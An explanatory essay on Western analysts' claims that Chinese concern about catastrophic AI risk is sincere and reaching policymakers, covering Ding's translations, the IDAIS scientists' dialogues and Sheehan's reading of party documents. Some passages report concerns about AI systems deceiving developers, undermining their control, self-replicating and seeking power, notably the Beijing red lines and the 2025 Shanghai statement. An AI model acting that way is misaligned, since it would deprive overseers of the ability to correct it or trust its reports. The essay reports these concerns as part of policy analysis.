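# Western analysts who argue that China's concern about AI safety is real and growing

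## The question before 2023, and Jeffrey Ding's translations

The United States and China lead in developing artificial intelligence, and scientists in both countries have warned that the most capable systems could cause a catastrophe. Several Western analysts and scientists argue that this concern is sincere in China and is spreading from scientists into government. In this debate, catastrophic risk means the risk of AI causing harm on the scale of mass death or worse. The harm could come from misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon, or from loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

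Whether the analysts are right matters for American policy, because a common argument in Washington is that restraint is pointless if China will not share it. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, summarized the argument as "if we slow down, China won't" and rejected it. He describes the longer version in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. It holds that the two countries are racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) and that the winner keeps a permanent advantage, so the only rational course is to go as fast as possible while denying China chips. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the belief in a permanent advantage helped motivate the Biden administration's chip restrictions.

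The argument rests on a premise about what powerful people in China want. Evidence of Chinese worry weakens that premise but doesn't refute it, since a government can fear a technology and still race to develop it. How much the evidence weakens the premise depends largely on who in China is worried, how worried they are, and about what.

### One word for safety and security

Identifying what China is concerned about is harder than it looks, because Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) distinguishes AI safety, which is about human control over AI, from AI security, which is about matters such as hacking and forbidden content.

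In July 2024, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for an "AI *anquan* supervision and regulation system". *Anquan* can mean "safety", which would suggest that the party leadership wants to guard against accidents and runaway systems. It can also mean "security", in which case the leadership wants more of what Chinese regulators were already doing, which was controlling the political content of chatbots' answers and protecting networks from intruders. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace prefers "safety". In an interview for Colville's *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), he pointed out that the phrase appears in a passage on public safety, and that party documents explaining it use terms once reserved for large industrial accidents. He also acknowledged that the party had mostly used the word for ideological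 security, political stability and control of content.

Alex Colville, who conducted that interview, is warier. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), he cites "AI *anquan*" standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released in March 2025. The standards require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a pledge on AI *anquan* three months earlier contributed to these standards. The term AI *anquan* in a Chinese document's title is therefore not enough to show concern about loss of control, and readers need to check which risks the document lists.

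### Who is concerned, and how strongly

The *China x AI Reference List* (2025), a reading guide for researchers, includes a warning against sentences of the form "China does X", because even the party-state is a collection of bodies and people with their own plans. Five kinds of actor matter here:

- scientists, such as Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
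- policy advisers, who write reports and help to draft standards at places such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry
- regulators, above all the Cyberspace Administration
- top leaders, meaning the Politburo and especially the seven members of its Standing Committee
- companies, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent

Expert discussion of AI risk and official statements about it do not move together. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reported in its newsletter AI Safety in China that experts at a World Internet Conference in late 2025 discussed the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), but that official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI. Yet the newsletter also recorded that early that year, one of China's seven top leaders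 had warned of unrestrained AI competition in a speech at Davos.

Claims about concern also differ in strength. Someone may be aware of a risk, worried by it, acting on it, or willing to slow down for it, and evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next. Zeng is plainly worried: he told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in the short term and the long term. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him along with Yao, who has called for attention to "existential risks" and expects sufficiently intelligent models to deceive people. (MIRI, a research institute in California, itself wants a halt to the most advanced AI, so it has a reason to collect such statements.)

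The position of Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is harder to classify. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. But in a 2025 interview he said that people should build stronger shields rather than dull a spear for fear of its sharpness. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports both, and adds that Huang's own academy has produced little safety research.

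### The analysts and their evidence

Sheehan works mainly from party and government documents, and lived in China for six years. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, two of the best-known computer scientists in the field, rely on personal contact. Since October 2023 they have met Chinese colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which staff of the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum organise. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, announced the first joint statement. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, relies on translation and started before the others.

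Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City when he was three and kept up his Chinese at a weekend school in an apartment basement. While he was studying at Oxford, a new research group there, the Centre for the Governance of AI, advertised for interns and preferred people who read Chinese. He recalled in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding* that he was researching a report for the group when he came across a 500-page book on China's AI strategy by Tencent and CAICT, one of many texts that few Western analysts had looked at. He translated chapters and emailed them to colleagues, who liked them, and in 2018 the emails became a newsletter, ChinAI. Ding describes it as a bet that Chinese people writing in Chinese are the best informed on many questions about Chinese AI.

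That bet also helps in judging whether Chinese concern about AI safety is a show for foreigners. Logogram's writer notes that most of the senior scientists' speeches and articles are in Chinese, on local platforms, for Chinese audiences, and are not promoted in English, so they are unlikely to be meant to fool Americans. The writer concedes that some experts may take up safety to look like farsighted members of a global elite, and thinks this is most likely where the interest is recent and shallow.

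### *Deciphering China's AI Dream*

The internship led to *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), published in March 2018. Ding set out to dispel four myths: that China's AI planning began with the national plan of July 2017, that its approach is top-down and monolithic, that it is winning an AI arms race, and that there is "little to no discussion" of AI ethics and safety in the country.

Ding offered three pieces of evidence against the claim that China was silent on AI safety. The Tencent and CAICT book, published in November 2017, has a chapter that goes through the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of safety and ethics guidelines from a California conference that year, and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. A wide range of Chinese researchers were helping to translate a report on ethical design by the IEEE, the international engineers' association. At a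 seminar to launch the book, speakers disagreed in public. The dean of Tsinghua University's law school thought people should embrace AI rather than worry too much about it, while the president of a Beijing institute for communication law wanted scholars to deal with the problems before they arrived.

Ding presented contrary evidence in the same pages, and it is at least as striking. Only one of the more than 150 people at the Asilomar conference worked at a Chinese institution. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had funded 37 AI safety researchers, none of them in China. Only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its letter against autonomous weapons were at Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong. The national plan promised ethical norms and the beginnings of a system for assessing AI *anquan* by 2025, but gave no specifics. Some Chinese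 AI leaders dismissed talk of regulation altogether. Tencent and CAICT also had a motive besides fear, since they presented leadership in AI ethics as a way for China to stop following and start setting the rules.

His own wording was modest: substantive discussions "are emerging".

### A philosopher, and some scientists

A better example came in mid-2018, when Ding devoted all of issue 14 of the newsletter, *The Bostrom of China?*, to a long essay by Zhao Tingyang, a well-known philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. (Nick Bostrom is the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* did much to start the Western debate.) Zhao separates near-term worries, such as unemployment and AI weapons, from superintelligence, which he treats as an existential risk. He proposes two conditions for living with it: energy must be so abundant that people and machines don't have to compete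 for it, and any AI that tries to rewrite its own programming should set off a built-in bomb that destroys it. He thinks a solution also needs a new kind of world politics, which he calls *tianxia*, "all-under-heaven". Ding ended his summary by saying he hoped to dispel "once and for all" the fiction that nobody in China discusses AI ethics.

Some Chinese scientists were also discussing the dangers of AI. Logogram traces Huang Tiejun's interest to a 2015 article on machines that surpass the human brain, in which he was hopeful but unsure whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the risks of AGI and ways to counter them. It was one of the first substantial Chinese treatments of the subject, though Logogram considers it rather confused. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, said in a 2022 speech that people had already lost control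 of neural networks while the machines' intelligence was still rudimentary. He was referring more to the unreliability of existing systems than to a takeover. These statements predate the international wave of alarm in 2023, so Chinese scientists were not simply joining in.

### What Ding told *Asterisk* in 2023

In June 2023 the magazine *Asterisk* asked Ding which misconception about Chinese AI annoyed him most. He answered, in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, that people overestimate it. Observers had hailed the Wu Dao 2.0 model as a sign of Chinese strength, but no paper or public access followed, and Chinese laboratories had needed about one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. He also returned to the idea that China's AI policy is centrally run. A recent reform had raised the science ministry's rank but taken away its control of large research grants, which could mean more central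 direction or less. He thought Americans paid too much attention to invention and too little to diffusion, the spread of a technology through the whole economy. About 400 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 100 in China.

All three corrections matter to the argument about restraint, because there is less reason to hurry when a rival is behind and loosely steered. They are not evidence of whether China is worried about AI safety.

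Ding and a co-author reviewed papers on some 20 Chinese language models and found that about half had a section on ethics, governance or safety, mostly about bias, fairness and toxic content rather than AGI. He thought that much of the interest in bias and fairness had come from Western organisations, while worry about privacy was home-grown. He cited Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University as a case of real alarm. Zhou, who leads one of the country's top AI teams, had argued in a China Computer Federation publication that researchers should not even touch "strong AI", a near equivalent of AGI. But Ding added that Chinese discussion of AGI and long-term safety was "not as robust and deep" as in Western countries.

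### Is the concern growing?

By January 2024 he sounded more confident. He told Sixth Tone that China had made "substantial progress" on the safety risks of more powerful systems, and that this progress came from laboratories and researchers, especially at Peking and Tsinghua universities, as well as from policy. But the same article reported that the state had made no major investment in safety research, and that Fu Jie, one of the few scientists in the field, could spend less than 30% of his time on it, partly for lack of money.

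Ding's later issues contain evidence both for and against growing concern. In the summer of 2025, ChinAI's *Abandoned?* revisited three Chinese safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for models) that had launched to some fanfare in 2023 and 2024. Two had apparently not been updated since January 2024 or earlier. CAICT was still publishing results for the third every quarter, but its latest round covered only hallucination (made-up answers), while the first had also tested for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". In March 2026, in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Ding corrected himself, saying he had missed a CAICT test of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which rated nine as medium risk and two as high. Policy advisers were therefore acting, and companies were taking part, but the tests he had missed concerned models that write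 code, not loss of control.

Around January 2026, Ding translated half of a CAICT report whose four authors came from the think tank, an industry alliance and two ministries, one of them the Ministry of Public Security. The title in ChinAI, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, keeps both senses of *anquan*. The report deals largely with jailbreaks, hacking tools and junk content, but it also lists "value alignment lapses", failures to make a model's goals match human values, among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models. Ding's examples in 2018 had come from a company's researchers, a think tank and a philosopher. The inclusion of people from ministries among the report's authors shows some growth in awareness.

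ChinAI is evidence that certain kinds of writing exist, but not of how common they are, because Ding translates what he finds important and readers chose the CAICT report by vote. He told *Asterisk* that someone needed to do the work more systematically. His writing strongly supports the claim that a Chinese debate exists and that outsiders miss it. It gives good support to the claim that some scientists are worried, but only patchy support to the claim that concern is growing. Ding also has no stake in exaggerating the alarm. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a ChinAI essay from May 2026, he made fun of predictions that AGI is two years away. In these translations, the clearest example of willingness to slow down is Zhou Zhihua's plea to leave strong AI alone, and Zhou was speaking as a scientist, not for a company or the state.

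## Bengio, Russell and the scientists' dialogues, from 2023

While Ding read what Chinese scientists were writing for each other, Bengio and Russell met some of those scientists and worked out what both sides would sign. In October 2023 they, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu and the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Diplomats call such meetings track II dialogue, because the scientists or former officials who attend don't speak for their governments.

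The group met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). It published its statement on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, organised the meeting with Russell's Berkeley centre and the Ditchley Foundation. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023) described the meeting's purpose as preventing the worst outcomes from AI, including human extinction.

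Nineteen people signed, but only four worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Yi Zeng and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The signatories agreed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". In the text that CHAI published, they also called on governments to make developers register models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies, and submit to independent audits. They wanted operators to immediately shut down every copy of a system that crosses certain red lines, and leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

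*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, also calls for a third. Its co-authors include Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and two Chinese scholars of governance, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, a day before the AI summit in Seoul.

### The Safe AI Forum

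Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked with FAR.AI on the Ditchley meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. FAR.AI gave the new group a legal and financial home. FAR.AI's history, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the forum's separation to the second half of 2024, but FAR.AI announced its completion only in May 2025, in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*. The two remain close, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the forum's board in a personal capacity. According to IDAIS, the forum takes no money from AI companies.

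The forum still runs the dialogues. Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* also lists governance research, workshops and advice to other nonprofits, and 80,000 Hours' *Safe AI Forum* lists a paper on which areas of technical safety rival countries could work on together. In March 2026 Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI to discuss safety with its dean, Yao, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

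### Red lines in Beijing, enforcement in Venice

The second meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as co-host. Its main product was a list of five red lines, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
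- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other lines

The signatories wanted countries to keep foreign companies out of their markets unless the companies' home countries had rules that met a global standard. International auditors would check whether the rules met it. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and both developers and governments would put at least a third of their AI research spending into safety.

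Thirteen of the signatories, about half, came from China. They included Xue Lan, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Huang Tiejun, who later spoke against blunting the spear. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, were the first signatories from Chinese AI developers.

In Venice, in September 2024, the group turned to enforcing the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals:

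- **Emergency preparedness.** National safety authorities would work through an international body to agree on model registration, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans.
- **Safety assurance.** The developer of any model above a set capability threshold would have to present a safety case, a quantitative argument that the design is safe, before releasing it. Independent auditors would check the case, and monitoring would continue after release.
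- **Verification research.** Governments and philanthropists would fund work on ways to check safety claims by developers and, eventually, by other states. Audits and mechanisms built into AI chips are two possibilities.

The Chinese signatories included Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng, Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The spending demand is less firm in the archived text, where the new research funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research and development. The figure is still one third in the version in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

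The verification proposal is most relevant to the American argument that restraint is pointless. If the United States could check what Chinese developers were doing, it would have less need to know how worried they were.

### Shanghai and London

The scientists met again in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss deception by AI systems. Earlier statements had placed the danger mostly in the future, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* noted that the signatories now believed some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their developers' control. They asked for red lines that outsiders could verify and for research on systems that are safe by design.

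IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the government think tank CAICT among the signatories. Fu Jie, who had earlier been short of time for safety research, signed as a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, attended but is not listed as a signatory.

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, was mainly about misuse. Its participants warned that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They wanted a binding legal agreement under which models with dangerous cyber capabilities would be tested, and if necessary delayed, before release. They thought delay especially important for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded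 them. Delays would be costly for the many Chinese companies that release open-weight models, so a statement calling for them was harder for Chinese scientists to sign than a general warning. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in Chinese and English.

The London text treats loss of control mainly as a more distant danger. Terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, so an agreement against them is easier to reach, but such an agreement is also weaker evidence that anyone fears runaway AI. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in a separate US-China dialogue on AI and national security, discussed the same shared worries about cyber and biological risks in *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast from July 2026.

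### What Bengio and Russell have argued

At the time of the Ditchley meeting, Bengio called on developers to show that their approach was safe before training and deploying a system. Russell agreed that if they couldn't, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." He made no exception for developers in either country.

Bengio spoke more directly about China after the Beijing meeting. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), he called the meeting "an extraordinary opportunity" to bring Chinese and Western experts together, and argued that the leading countries in AI need to collaborate to avoid future catastrophes. His argument is based on shared need, so it would hold even if the Chinese government were not yet worried, though cooperation would then be harder to get.

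Both men kept meeting Chinese scientists. Concordia AI reported that Bengio took part in a safety forum in Shanghai in July 2024 with Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhou Bowen and Gao Wen, the head of a major laboratory. A year later he gave a keynote at the World AI Conference in the same city, where Russell sat on a panel with Yao and Zhou.

The London statement, their latest joint position, describes a "common threat" and gives leading AI countries, "the US and China in particular", a special responsibility for coordination. Bengio has continued to warn of the risks since then, telling CBS News on 24 November 2026 that "we're racing towards huge dangers" (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

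### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of the dialogues often compare them to the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons, and about thirty met in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Gardels credits the conferences, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, with helping bring about the partial ban on nuclear tests, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on missile defences, and the bans on chemical and biological weapons. He is hardly neutral, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting. It is also hard to separate the scientists' influence from the governments' own reasons for signing. The test ban came six years after the first Pugwash conference, and IDAIS is only three years old.

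People who compare the dialogues to Pugwash usually don't mention that Soviet participants there had closer ties to their government than the Americans did. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) point this out in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers published on the same day as the Ditchley statement. They expected the same of Chinese participants, and warned that such ties might limit what those participants could say. But people with such ties are also better placed to pass on what they hear to their government.

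Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* examines a more technical kind of contact, in which rival states share technology that makes nuclear weapons safer and more secure. China is one of its cases. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes the background in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Scientific cooperation between the United States and China followed the political opening of the early 1970s. China was a latecomer and eager to learn, and work on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon began.

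On this account the politicians moved first, so the Chinese case gives less reason than Pugwash to hope that scientists can bring their governments together. It also shows that a country may join safety work largely to acquire know-how. Guest and colleagues also listed the spread of technical knowledge among the dangers of AI dialogues, and advised organisers to keep to conceptual questions.

### From signatures to national concern

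The same guide advises organisers to pick participants who will engage constructively, for example because they are keen to improve AI safety. A group chosen this way will agree that safety matters, whatever most of their colleagues think. The statements are therefore good evidence that some of China's most eminent computer scientists are worried, but poor evidence of how common that worry is. Guest and colleagues wanted to publicise the concern among experts in both countries rather than measure it, so that neither side would skip precautions in the belief that the other would not take them.

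Few companies are represented among the signatories, and nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent signed any of the first four statements. On the American side, Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only employee of a leading developer to sign.

A signature also doesn't settle what a company will do. Zhipu's chief executive signed the red line against systems that improve themselves without human approval and assistance, but by November 2026 the company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The red line's wording is loose enough to allow this if people approve and assist each step.

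China may also gain standing from these meetings. The Shanghai dialogue ended the day before the 2025 World AI Conference opened there. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its tentative headquarters. A government that wants to lead on AI governance has reason to welcome famous foreign scientists, whether or not it shares their fears.

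There is some evidence on the other side. In Beijing the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. But this is the organisers' account and doesn't name the officials, who may just have been polite to their guests. Geoffrey Hinton's meetings in Shanghai in July 2025 are better documented. Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Both officials talked about combining development with safety. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, but the official summaries don't specify which risks they discussed.

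Ya-Qin Zhang has made the strongest claim that the dialogues influenced policy. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes him saying after Venice that many governments, "including China", had used the dialogues' statements as a reference in drawing up policies and regulations. But Zhang named no policy, and he helped convene the dialogues. At least one official position can't have come from them, because MIRI quotes the foreign ministry supporting talks on an international institution to govern AI in October 2023, the month of the first meeting.

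The clearest sign of the dialogues' influence is a risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025, written with Concordia AI. It sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory also tested 18 models against them. Most of these red lines resemble the Beijing list, and researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. But Western developers' frameworks cover similar risks, so the dialogues may have been only one source among several.

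Some of the concern comes from outside the group. At the 2025 conference, Zheng Nanning, an academician who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI that controls its own training could exceed "human forecasts and control". He had not previously spoken in public about such risks, and he had signed none of the statements, so the organisers' choice of guests can't explain his view. Scientists like Zheng do not make policy, but China's leaders listen to some of them.

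*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that when American AI executives renewed calls for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". The IDAIS scientists had made narrower requests, for limits on particular dangerous abilities and delays for particular models, so the ministry was not rejecting their proposals. But its response showed that the government did not yet publicly share their alarm.

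## Matt Sheehan's case from Chinese policy documents, 2024 and 2025

The dialogues showed that some eminent Chinese scientists were worried, but not that their worry had reached policymakers. Sheehan (2024) argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that concern about catastrophic risk had built up first among China's leading scientists and was now "gaining some traction in the country's top policy circles". His evidence is a series of papers, official documents and public statements, from a 2021 research article to a July 2024 decision by the Communist Party's leadership.

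### From a research paper to Xi Jinping

The sequence starts with *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which Huang Tiejun wrote with six others. They argued that an AGI able to improve itself could set off an "intelligence explosion" and far exceed human abilities, and that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". They saw three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people can't control. They proposed assessing a system's abilities, motives and behaviour, and strictly constraining its basic values during research.

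Sheehan concedes that none of this was new. The paper's reference list includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He is interested in one of the co-authors, Gao Wen, who sits on several of the government's high-level advisory bodies. When Sheehan was writing, Gao was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. But that session was in 2018, three years before the paper, so it doesn't show that the Politburo heard these arguments from him. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper through a project on AI *anquan* and "autonomous controllability", a phrase that Chinese planners use for technology that doesn't depend on foreigners. Sheehan warns that party leaders who spoke of "controllable" AI in those years seemed to mean national control over the technology rather than technical safety.

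In September 2021 a science ministry expert committee chaired by Xue Lan issued six ethical norms for AI, including one to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan calls this the first hint that worries about frontier AI were entering policy, but only a hint, because the norms were non-binding and came from a single ministry. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes followed in 2022 from the Cyberspace Administration. They required "safety/security evaluations" meant to catch politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights.

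AI safety became much more prominent after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full day of talks on frontier safety in June 2023. Andrew Yao, who had mentioned the subject in lectures since about 2020, spoke about it more often and more urgently, and that October he signed the first IDAIS statement. The same month, Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, whose wording on human control is almost the same as that of the 2021 norms. In Sheehan's view, this made one ministry's principle a principle of the top leadership. The similar wording suggests a link, but "human control" is a common enough phrase that Xi's drafters may not have taken it from the ministry.

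At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, China joined 28 other parties in a declaration on frontier AI that mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister and former AI researcher, represented China. Sheehan did not treat this as proof of concern, because the declaration imposed no new requirements and Chinese officials feared being left out of international rule-making. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the only Chinese signatory to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments was a company, Zhipu AI. The signatories promised to set risk thresholds at which they would take protective measures.

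Talks between the two governments in Geneva that month were less encouraging. According to a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, the Americans brought some of their best technical people to discuss safety, but the Chinese delegation consisted more of foreign-affairs officials and had other priorities, and the talks stalled.

### How scientists reach the leadership

Sheehan thinks scientists' worries reach political leaders more easily in China than in the United States. Technology executives often dominate American debates on AI policy. Chinese executives are less willing and less able to play that role, while academics fill the government's advisory bodies and help to develop policy. In his interview with Colville, he said that regulators had certainly consulted professors at Peking and Tsinghua universities, and that Yao had received a personal letter from Xi. But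 when Colville asked what the top leaders understood about AI, he answered that "we don't really know", and he described the evidence that Yao's warnings were reaching them as circumstantial.

Academics changed Chinese AI policy in one well-documented case, but they were asking for looser rules. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and all their models' answers. According to the Carnegie Endowment history, scholars held roundtables and proposed changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. Leaders were worried about a weak economy, so they had their own reasons to agree. A request to slow companies down would be a harder test of the scientists' influence.

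The scientists also disagreed with each other. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Yao said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated", and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. Gao, the scientist with the best-known access to the Politburo, described AGI as a distant possibility, and so was less alarmed than Yao, at least about timing.

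Paper counts support Sheehan's claim that safety research was growing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) counted about 18 papers a month on frontier safety from Chinese institutions in 2024, up from about seven in 2023. The rate was steady during 2024, which may mean that interest had levelled off. Most of the work came from universities, and Sheehan notes that China's leading AI companies produced little safety research compared with their American counterparts.

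### The Third Plenum clause

The most important item in Sheehan's case is one clause in the resolution that the party's Central Committee adopted at its third plenum in July 2024. Third plenums set economic and social policy for about five years. In the official English version, the party will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) wrote of an "AI security supervision system". The party's translators chose "safety", although they had used "security" in some earlier documents.

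Sheehan bases his reading on where the clause appears, not on how it is translated. It is in a long section on national security, in a subsection on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological dangers. He infers that the leaders had in mind large threats to the public, comparable to industrial accidents or epidemics. He is confident that they didn't mean censorship, because the resolution deals with generative AI in a different passage. Bit Wise quotes that passage in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. It is about improving how China develops and manages generative AI, and it appears in a section on cyberspace and public opinion.

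This is a good argument against the censorship reading, but a weaker one that the clause is about runaway AI, because the first half of the same sentence is about strengthening cybersecurity. Given that context, the clause could just as well refer to hacked AI systems, or to faulty ones in hospitals and power grids.

The official commentaries don't settle the matter. An explainer published with the resolution mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations", but none of the dangers specific to frontier AI. A later article in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, was much closer to Western discussions of AI safety, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models safe and controllable. But it was written by a senior official in Jiangsu province, not a national leader. Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration,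 gave his interpretation on 12 August. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he first discussed building up China's own large models and computing power, and only then turned to safety "bottom lines".

When the resolution came out, Sheehan wrote on social media that the clause was "the clearest indication we've seen" that concern about AI safety had reached China's top leaders and that they intended to act. By late August, after the commentaries had been published, he described a "mixed picture". He still thought the party was planning to act against large-scale risks, but it was unclear which ones.

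Sheehan also thought China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as they were about safety. Their advisers often repeated a party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." He thought binding international agreements were unlikely and hoped at most for narrow technical cooperation. He argued that concern about safety was rising alongside the drive to catch up, not that it was replacing that drive.

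### The institute that came

Sheehan said one sign to watch for was a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, which test frontier models for dangerous abilities. The mission, leadership and powers of such an institute would reveal something about the government's priorities.

Several groups competed for the role, setting up institutions in Beijing and Shanghai and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In February 2025, a coalition launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study of CnAISDA, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

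The association's founders were already prominent in the dialogues: Yao, Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Fu Ying. Singer and colleagues think they are sincerely concerned about catastrophic risk and had pushed for such a body since Britain and the United States created theirs in late 2023. At its launch, the association circulated a document that proposed agreeing on red lines, and on thresholds to give early warning when an AI system might cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence.

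Singer and colleagues found, however, that the association had no separate staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. The association's phone number and address were at Tsinghua University, and its website was only in English. It didn't test models itself, although members such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory did. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order.

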